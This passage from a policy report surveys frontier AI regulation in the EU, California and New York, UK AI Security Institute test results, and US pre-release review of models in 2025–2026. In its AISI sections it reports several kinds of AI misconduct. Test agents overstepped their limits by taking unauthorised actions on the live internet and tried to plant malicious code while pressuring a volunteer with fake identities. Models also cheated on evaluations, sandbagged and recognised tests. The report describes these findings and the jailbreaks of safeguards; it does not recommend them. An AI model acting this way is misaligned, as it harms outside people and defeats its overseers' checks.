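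The Act may not cover these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exempts the companies' internal tests. The Commission could reply that the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, and that a model inside another company's computers is clearly operating in those conditions. If the lawyers are right, the code's promises about risks during development would be partly voluntary, and the law would be weakest during development, when a company knows least about what its model can do.

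Press and legal accounts up to early December mention no fines or compulsory evaluations. Four months is too short to judge the system by its fines, since the Commission must give a company at least 21 days just to answer its preliminary findings. The requests already put pressure on companies to respond that voluntary programmes could not guarantee, because a company that ignores them risks a penalty.

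### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on "large" developers, whose annual revenue combined with that of their affiliates exceeds $500 million. A start-up below that threshold is exempt from those duties even if it trains a very powerful model.

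A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must also cover the security of model weights, the use of outside assessors, and dangers from models the company uses only internally. When the company releases a new model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and the extent of outsiders' involvement. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

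The law protects employees who report serious dangers and requires companies to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is fairly narrow. A model that escapes its developer's control counts if it causes death or injury, or if it deceives the developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would probably count only if it met the second test.

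California's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. Stelling and colleagues point out that this includes violations of a company's own framework, but that it is legally unclear what would count as one. For a company with $20 billion in annual sales, $1 million is 0.005 percent of the total. A fine that small would matter mainly because it would embarrass the company, although a company could be fined for several violations.

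### New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois audit

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The original bill would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The agreed version dropped the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

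New York's amended law applies to the same large developers as SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours, a stricter deadline than SB 53's. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and publish annual reports. California has no comparable body dedicated to frontier AI, so New York may be better at noticing when a company doesn't follow its own framework.

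Charnock, Williams and colleagues report that Illinois's SB 315, a 2026 measure, would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they are complying. Neither of the other states requires this.

### One promise in four texts

The table follows the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework into the three later instruments.

| | Seoul commitments | EU code and AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
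|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a framework | Companies that signed | Signatories with systemic-risk models; others must prove compliance another way | Large developers | Large developers, from January 2027 |
| Who can read it | The public | The AI Office; the public gets a summary if this helps to reduce risk | The public, with some redactions | The public, with some redactions |
| What became enforceable | Nothing | Assessing and reducing systemic risks adequately | Publishing a framework, following it and not lying about it | Much the same as in California |
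| Maximum fine | None | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| What the company still chooses | Whether to keep the promise, and everything in the framework | Its risk levels and safeguards, unless the AI Office objects | Its thresholds and safeguards, and when to change them | Much the same as in California |

The largest developers that do business in California must now publish their frameworks by law. A company that signed the Seoul commitments and published nothing risked only bad publicity, but it could now be sued if the law covers it. The European code is weaker than the Seoul text on this one point, because officials receive the full framework while the public may get only a summary or nothing.

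The laws differ more in how they treat a promise after a company publishes it. California's SB 53 holds a company to its current promise but gives the state no power to object that the promise is too weak. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, but it allows such a change if the company publishes the new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days. In Europe, the AI Office could ask whether the new framework still kept systemic risk at an acceptable level, and could demand changes if it did not.

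### Federal attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1. Later that year, supporters tried and failed to attach a similar measure to a defence bill.

In an executive order of 11 December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. States with such laws could lose some federal money for broadband. Hochul still signed New York's RAISE Act about a week later.

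An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one, and a court can strike one down if it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. The administration acknowledged this in March 2026 when it published proposals for a federal law to replace state rules it considered unduly burdensome. If Congress replaced SB 53 with an equivalent national duty, companies would have one set of rules and the public would lose little. If it cancelled the state laws without replacing them, developers that did no business in Europe could again choose whether to publish a framework.

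### Cost and conflicting rules

Companies' main complaint about the state laws is that fifty legislatures could produce fifty sets of rules. Existing laws already differ. If thieves stole Heron's weights but nobody was hurt, the European code would give the company five days to report the theft. The theft would not be reportable in California, where the law counts stolen weights as an incident only if the theft leads to death or injury. The company's lawyers would have to check each definition while its engineers were still dealing with the break-in.

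Still, the complaint overstates the differences. New York rewrote its bill to resemble California's, and SB 53 lets companies meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that the state accepts as equivalent. A single framework can also cover several laws. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws on both the European code and SB 53 to show how a developer might write one. The burden would grow if other states added different tests or audits, as Illinois proposes to do.

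Cost is a weak objection to SB 53, because its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, most of which already had a framework. The objection is stronger in Europe, where the computing threshold is lower and applies regardless of revenue. The code lets smaller companies comply in simpler ways, but a developer with 50 employees would still have to assess risks, find outside testers and answer the AI Office's questions.

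Google signed the code but warned that it could slow the development and use of AI in Europe, partly by delaying approvals and exposing trade secrets. The Commission replies that the code saves companies work, because without it they would have to devise their own way of complying with the Act. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the Act itself. A better reply is that the riskiest models come from a few very large companies, which can afford the work. That holds only if the Commission raises the threshold before hundreds of ordinary models cross it.

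## What Britain's institute found and what its tests can show, 2025 to 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff, about three times as many as in May 2024, according to the 2025–26 accounts of DSIT, the technology department that ran it until Andy Burnham's reorganisation. AISI's budget that year was £66 million. DSIT planned to cut this by 9 percent, before accounting for inflation, to £60 million a year until 2029–30, although AISI's tests now use far more computing power than in 2024.

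The institute still has no basis in statute, so it gets models through access agreements with the major developers. It signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. But Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without a British test, and the US government now asks companies for first access to their most capable models. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder. Ministers have another reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI and Anthropic, which will provide up to £200 million in resources for a new British biosecurity laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026).

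Until late 2025, AISI shared its results mainly with officials and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It has since published tests of named models, studies of its own methods and a detailed account of an accident, though it keeps the details of high-risk tasks secret.

### How the tests have changed

In 2024 the institute mostly gave models separate hacking challenges, each with one hidden flag. A real intruder has to complete many steps in the right order, and a model that can do each step may still fail to combine them. AISI therefore began building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model attacks from start to finish.

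| | 2024 | 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Separate challenges | Simulated company networks as well as separate challenges |
| Limit on each attempt | 100 messages on the public challenges | Up to 100 million tokens on a simulated network |
| Biology | Multiple-choice questions in the published tests | Open questions, written laboratory procedures and novices doing laboratory work |
| Safeguards | How often existing attacks made a model comply | How long experts need to find an attack that works on many kinds of request |

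A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. A lower token limit could make recent models look weaker than they are, as with o1 in 2024.

### The Frontier AI Trends Report

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of tests of more than 30 systems. The institute's publications list included no second edition as of late November 2026. The scores below are well out of date, but they show how quickly models had improved.

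| Task | Earlier models | Best models in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks for someone with under a year's experience | Under 9% in late 2023 | 50% |
| Software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% |
| Simplified steps towards self-copying | Under 5% in early 2023 | Over 60% |
| Open questions in biology | 40% below the experts' score in 2022 | 60% above it |

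The self-copying result is less alarming than it sounds. Models did best at early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto another computer and keep running there. The tasks were also easier than their real-world equivalents.

The biology tests now involved people as well as models. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a procedure for recovering a virus. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one as those who had only the internet. Odds are successes divided by failures, so if 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, about 54 percent of the AI group would have. The 95 percent confidence interval was wide, from 2.8 to 7.9, presumably because few people took part.

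Writing a feasible procedure is easier than carrying it out. The institute reported that novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that heavier users were more likely to succeed. But it gave few details of these studies, and this link may exist partly because more determined people both asked more questions and worked harder.

The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system they tested. They took 10 minutes to break one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to break those of another released six months later. Safeguards on other subjects were often much easier to break. More capable models were not noticeably harder to jailbreak, so the strength of a model's safeguards seemed to depend mainly on how much effort the company had put into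 them.

Seven hours of expert work would deter many amateurs, but not a well-funded group. The report didn't name the two systems, so a business choosing between models couldn't tell which had the weak protections.

According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, which means tasks grow almost sixfold in a year instead of almost threefold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both released in spring 2026, exceeded even the faster trend.

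UK AISI also found that open-weight models were catching up with closed ones in hacking ability. Recent open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas the lag was six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautioned that the next open models might not repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they do, safeguards on the best closed models may give defenders only a few months to prepare before criminals can download a model with similar abilities.

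### Mythos Preview and the small network

When the Trends Report came out, models still struggled with AISI's simulated networks. On a network with nine flags, they could increasingly find the easiest of the first three but rarely found the other two. Four months later, a model took over an entire simulated network.

This network, called The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. An attack takes 32 steps, and the institute estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. On separate expert-level challenges, which no model could solve before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time.

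The model failed on a second network, which simulated an industrial control system. It got stuck in the network's ordinary office computers, so the test revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. According to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version later completed that network in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten, up from three. The increase on The Last Ones could be luck, since each version had only ten attempts, but completing a network that no model had completed before is better evidence of improvement.

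Nobody was defending the networks, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, vulnerable company systems once it had access to the network, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### The hardened network

The institute's next major test addressed part of that question. The institute and the American security firm SpecterOps spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company that does sensitive commercial research. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. The company's network follows many recommended security practices, and the builders did not plant a way in. To succeed, a model had to gain administrative control of the research systems without human help.

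AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reported that two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The times and costs come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost of using the model |
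|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure problem. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

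Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists them from the technical report:

- OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks were off.
- Automated security software protected the computers, but there were no active defenders, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion.
- A setup error gave the models extra starting access, so they could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers.
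- One Windows security feature was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.

Unlike most companies' networks, this one was also small and had no real users or cloud services. A real company's network could be harder or easier to attack, since large networks have more defences but also more forgotten accounts and old equipment.

The setup error is the most awkward of these conditions because it let the models skip a stage that the designers had meant to include. The result therefore shows that the models could take over a hardened network from a favourable starting point, but not whether they could have reached that point from outside. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure suggests that the error alone did not make the network easy to take over.

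Sampling error is a smaller problem. A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would have only about a 5 percent chance of succeeding in all 12 runs, so the true rate under these conditions is probably at least 78 percent. At $168 a run, an attacker could easily afford to try again after a failure.

The test also did not measure the danger from the publicly available model. In September OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's own tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but 8.5 percent of requests still got through, and Zero Energy shows how much an attacker might gain from a successful jailbreak or a stolen copy of the weights.

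### What the tests changed

The institute says that finding and fixing flaws with developers is a key part of its work, and in September 2025 it published an account of its voluntary work with OpenAI and Anthropic on model security. But the Trends Report names no flaw that a company repaired because of a British test. Its best evidence of improvement is that the time needed to break a system's protections rose from 10 minutes to seven hours.

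AISI attributes that progress to new training methods, live monitoring of conversations, and companies' efforts to find and repair universal jailbreaks quickly. Its own experts were finding such jailbreaks, so they may have contributed. However, the two systems may have come from different companies, and developers were also running their own tests and hiring other outside testers. The comparison is good evidence that some safeguards improved, but weak evidence that the institute caused the improvement.

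The institute could fairly easily produce stronger evidence by reporting the date it told a company about a flaw, the date the company fixed it, and how long the same team then needed to break the model again. This information would not reveal how the jailbreak worked.

It is also unclear whether the institute's tests influenced OpenAI's risk rating. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released it to the public within days, rating its cyber capability "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework. The institute claims only that its results support OpenAI's view, which OpenAI could have reached from its own tests. Independent confirmation still has some value, because outsiders would otherwise have to rely on OpenAI's own assessment of how dangerous the model is.

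The timing also suggests that the test did not delay the release. Four days of testing is a small burden on a company, and if the median run was typical, the 12 runs used only about $2,000 worth of model usage, so it is hard to call the test bureaucratic. Whether it was effective depends partly on who acts on it. The clearest response came from outside the AI industry, when the NCSC told organisations to reassess their defences after the result appeared. That advice was plainly linked to the test, but nobody has yet measured how many organisations followed it.

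### Attackers with more time and better tools

A failure in a test shows only that a model failed with the tools, instructions and budget it had. When AISI spent two weeks improving the software that connects one leading model to its tools, the model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by almost 10 percentage points. The best version of the software needed about 13 percent as many tokens as the basic version to reach the same score. A poorly equipped tester can therefore underestimate what a model can do and overestimate the tokens it needs.

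The American contractor Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. Cheap software for directing the models then closed the gap, according to Constantin (2026) in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*. Anyone who had used the first ranking to decide which models were safe to release would have misjudged some of them.

The same is true of the successes on Zero Energy. Better software, a larger budget or a human expert guiding the model could have improved the results, and the institute did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. A test can therefore prove that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one, though testers are less likely to miss an ability if they try harder to find it.

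Some problems appear only when people start using a model for long and varied tasks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic added a 24-hour review before letting Mythos Preview work more widely as an agent inside the company. The most worrying behaviour emerged only after that review, in monitored internal use. The commentary concludes that testing before release is still necessary, but argues for relying more on staged releases, live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether to continue.

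### A British test that reached real people

AISI's own testing demonstrated this in July 2026. It was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models and 122 runs, and had given the models internet access so that they could download tools. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs.

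In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused. The institute stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real harm, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two. So nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21 percent, evidently included such behaviour, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. These rates may not apply elsewhere. The runs weren't independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, and in some runs faulty instructions led the model to conclude that it could not solve the task by permitted means. Faulty instructions don't explain all the misbehaviour,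 though, since in other runs the agent had what it needed to solve the task properly.

The institute admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved, and that it had no live monitoring designed for this test. It has since begun adding live monitoring and tighter network controls, and planned an outside review by METR. This is the best-documented case of a British test leading to changes, although most of them were to the institute's own procedures.

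A government tester can evidently create some of the risk it exists to measure. Stricter controls are an obvious remedy, but a model without internet access may fail at tasks that a criminal's copy could complete. The institute plans to allow internet access only where a test needs it and to restrict what the model can do online.

### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, good results are weak evidence of how it will behave in real use. Suppose a model would misbehave in 5 percent of real tasks but never in a test it recognises, and it recognises 90 percent of tests. Testers would see misbehaviour in only 0.5 percent of tests, and would probably see none in 100 tests.

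In April 2026 AISI reported that it had put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated test environment and tried to hide from the agent where it was running. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. This shows that an agent can work out that a testing body is running it, but not that it would then change its behaviour.

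Sandbagging is when a model deliberately does worse than it could. AISI confirmed that models can sandbag subtly when asked to, while performing normally on harmless tasks. By December 2025 it had not detected a model sandbagging without being asked. That is some reassurance, but its detection methods were unreliable. One method looks for signs of sandbagging in a model's answers and written reasoning, and another, called a deception probe, looks for them in its internal activity. The probes worked well on small models, but both methods became less accurate when a larger model used tools to carry out a complex task. Sandbagging is hard to detect partly because a deliberate failure can look just like an honest mistake.

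Rost argues that even full access to a model's weights and training records does not solve the problem when the model can detect an evaluation and adjust to it. The results with small models suggest this is too pessimistic for some systems, since access to internal activity clearly helped. They don't show that such access will keep helping as models become more capable.

Cheating can inflate scores, because a model that takes a forbidden shortcut may do well without having the skill the test was meant to measure. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers therefore have to read the record of an attempt as well as its score.

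Models can also mistake the real world for a test. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which it had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected Claude to the open internet. For the July incident, AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, and described the evidence as mixed. Either explanation is worrying, because the agent may have been willing to deceive real people to finish a task, or it may not have known they were real, a mistake it could repeat in ordinary use.

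### Joint tests and programmes in Asia

The global network of institutes that the United States announced in 2024 is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. After the practice exercise with Llama 3.1, its members published a joint exercise on testing agents in July 2025, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. According to AISI, they met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue working out international best practice.

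By working together, small institutes can share scarce experts and avoid repeating one another's tests. Common methods would also make results easier to compare between countries. But the network's published work is mostly about how to test, and its members rely on their own arrangements to get unreleased models. Pairs of institutes do more testing of particular models. In 2026 the British and American institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found it worse at hacking than the leading American closed models. Britain has also agreed to work with Germany and Australia.

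China has a research body with a similar name, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Its staff helped to lead *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference with contributors from Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei as well as European universities. The report recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before release, with thresholds set in advance, when the possible harm would be widespread and hard to reverse. That is close to what Britain's institute does, and it goes well beyond the content checks that dominate China's compulsory assessments. Britain tests for catastrophic risks in detail but, unlike China, cannot compel developers to submit their models.

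Qiao and colleagues also assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for frontier AI risks, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most had made more progress in setting up institutions than in technical evaluation or checking that companies comply. At most seven countries, fewer than 30 percent, had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Public documents may understate what governments do in private, especially in security work, and Qiao and colleagues warn against treating the results as a ranking.

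Other Asian governments take part mainly through joint work. Singapore's institute helped with the first exercise in 2024, and South Korea has hosted an AI summit and the network's 2026 meeting. Neither role gives a government early access to an American company's next model, so each institute still has to negotiate that access itself.

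## The return of pre-release testing in the United States in 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order inviting AI companies to let the government examine their most capable models before release. He had revoked Biden's reporting rule on his first day back in office, and in May he had called off the signing of an earlier draft of the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two new Anthropic models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone.

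### Why the administration changed course

The main cause was Claude Mythos Preview, the model that took over a small simulated company network in a British test. In April, Anthropic shared it with only a limited group of companies and institutions because it was too good at finding software flaws to release more widely. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon had similar abilities. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that these advances had led even the administration's strongest supporters of deregulation to accept exceptions.

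Both defenders and attackers can use a model like this. A hospital that gets it a month early can find and repair its own weak points before criminals can use the same model to look for them. The government can organise that head start only if it knows what the model can do and who has it. This helps explain why early access appealed to some officials who disliked regulation.

Officials were also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them. One person familiar with the plan told Axios that work on it had begun before Mythos, so the change was less sudden than it looked (*Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, 2026). Economic advisers worried that new rules would complicate launches, while national security officials worried about a major cyberattack.

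The administration was also feuding with Anthropic, which had built Mythos. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using the company's models. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which stopped defence contractors from using its models on government work. By late April the White House was looking for a way around its ban so that agencies could use Mythos.

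### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May the US center announced access agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to the renegotiated ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST said the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It did not name them, so outsiders could not tell how many were American models awaiting release.

The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. Both provisions address a weakness of the center. Kahn (2026) noted in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that its staff did not necessarily have access to classified information or the most advanced hacking expertise.

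The companies had their own reasons to cooperate. They wanted to get defensive tools to the people who protect computer systems, and they recognised that a partnership might spare them "more draconian steps", according to Axios.

### The draft that Trump abandoned

The White House invited technology executives to watch Trump sign an executive order on 21 May. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already on their way to Washington. The draft order would have let companies submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported it.

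David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, called the president that morning. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies compete with Anthropic and OpenAI, also called. Trump told reporters, "I really thought that could have been a blocker", according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026).

Sacks feared that voluntary vetting would act as a licensing system in practice, that it would slow American companies while their Chinese rivals carried on, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) conceded that a 90-day review would be a real burden and that voluntary programmes can become mandatory. But they pointed out that the draft order expressly disclaimed any licensing power. They argued that without an order, the government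 would still get involved through private deals with no stable rules, and would probably overreach in a crisis.

Officials were also fighting over who would do the testing. The Commerce Department wanted to keep the lead, the intelligence agencies wanted it, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been directing much of the response to Mythos. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, had suggested reviewing models as the Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, publicly rebuked him, but Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had asked for compulsory tests.

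The order that Trump signed 12 days later kept the disclaimer and cut the maximum review from 90 days to 30. The shorter limit matters to the testers as well as the companies. Neil Chilson, a policy analyst, noted that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, if every model got the full review, the government would be reviewing six models at once under a 90-day limit and two under a 30-day limit.

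### Section 3, step by step

Most of Executive Order 14409 concerns the government's own cyber defences. Section 3 covers frontier models. If the company behind Heron, the imaginary hacking model, took part, the process would go like this:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, design a classified benchmark that measures how good models are at hacking. The Commerce Department, which houses the US center, only advises.
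2. The director of the NSA consults other officials and decides what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model".
3. Heron's company asks the government whether Heron qualifies. It can do this while the model is still in development.
4. If Heron qualifies, the company gives the government access for up to 30 days, under rules that protect its trade secrets.
5. The company and the government together choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, which get Heron early to strengthen their defences.
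6. The company releases Heron to everyone else when it chooses.

Under the order, the 30 days run up to the release to other trusted partners, though press accounts often describe them as a wait before public release. If those partners then had Heron for three weeks, the public could get it 51 days after the government did.

The order doesn't specify what should happen if the government finds something alarming. It also doesn't cover dangers other than hacking, so a model that could help make a biological virus but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the programme will have gaps if major developers decline to join or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also warns that attackers could target a government store of sensitive details about models.

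Section 3 of the White House order ends with a clause stating that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. The clause is narrow because another part of the order preserves every power agencies already have under other laws. An agency that could require a licence before 2 June could still require one afterwards. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

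### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for cyber defence.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive to stop any foreign national from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it disabled both models worldwide.

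The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same flaws. Every model the company tested could also write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

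The administration did not publish the directive, and Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials feared that people could get around the models' safeguards, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the safety problem and return Fable to general release as soon as possible (InfoQ, 2026).

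Lawyers had to infer the legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concluded that it was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for exports that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters to companies that sell chips to China, usually about particular customers, but it had never sent one covering every foreigner in the world.

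The directive also applied to people inside the United States because export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as a "deemed export", even if nothing crosses a border. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. It advises businesses to check whether their own software automatically sends requests to either model, since a foreign employee might be using one without knowing it.

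The dispute lasted 18 days. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", and on 30 June he withdrew the controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also interrupted harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Anthropic's evidence suggests that the directive did little for security, because other models already offered the abilities that prompted it. The directive also cut off access to a model used by hundreds of millions of people, by the company's count. But nearly all the public evidence comes from Anthropic, and officials may have known something they did not disclose.

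The government also had some reason to act quickly. Anthropic had said publicly that the technology behind Fable was too dangerous to release without safeguards, so a report that someone had bypassed them was bound to cause alarm. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, wrote that a government will eventually believe a company that describes its product as a munition often enough.

Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. The lack of stated reasons encouraged that suspicion, but nobody has produced direct evidence for it.

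The two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy the technique is to find. Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure if a small, older model could do the same things. A shared scale would have let officials and the company debate specifics before anyone switched off a product.

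Anthropic agreed in principle that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but said they should do so under a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### The limits on GPT-5.6

Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Lutnick told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model. A person familiar with the request said the government intervened because the model's abilities were "Mythos-like".

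OpenAI agreed, and about 20 companies got access on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, explain that OpenAI sent names to the government, which gave feedback. OpenAI publicly objected to the process in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), saying that it should not become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders.

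The US center tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The public release came on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. OpenAI had planned about two more weeks of testing by human experts anyway, so the request may have delayed the release by less than 13 days.

A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", but a White House official rejected the term. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in a statement quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that the companies alone decided when and how widely to release their models.

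### Who chooses the customers

Anthropic and OpenAI each ran a programme that gave selected organisations early use of their best hacking models. Anthropic's, called Project Glasswing, had about 200 members by June. In the spring, the White House had reportedly stopped Anthropic from adding some companies, although Kahn noted that it had not applied the same scrutiny to OpenAI's programme for GPT-5.5.

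In July CNBC reported that both companies would now need explicit government approval for their lists. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, the approvals would go through Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software flaws. A White House official again replied that the government does not approve AI releases and that taking part is voluntary.

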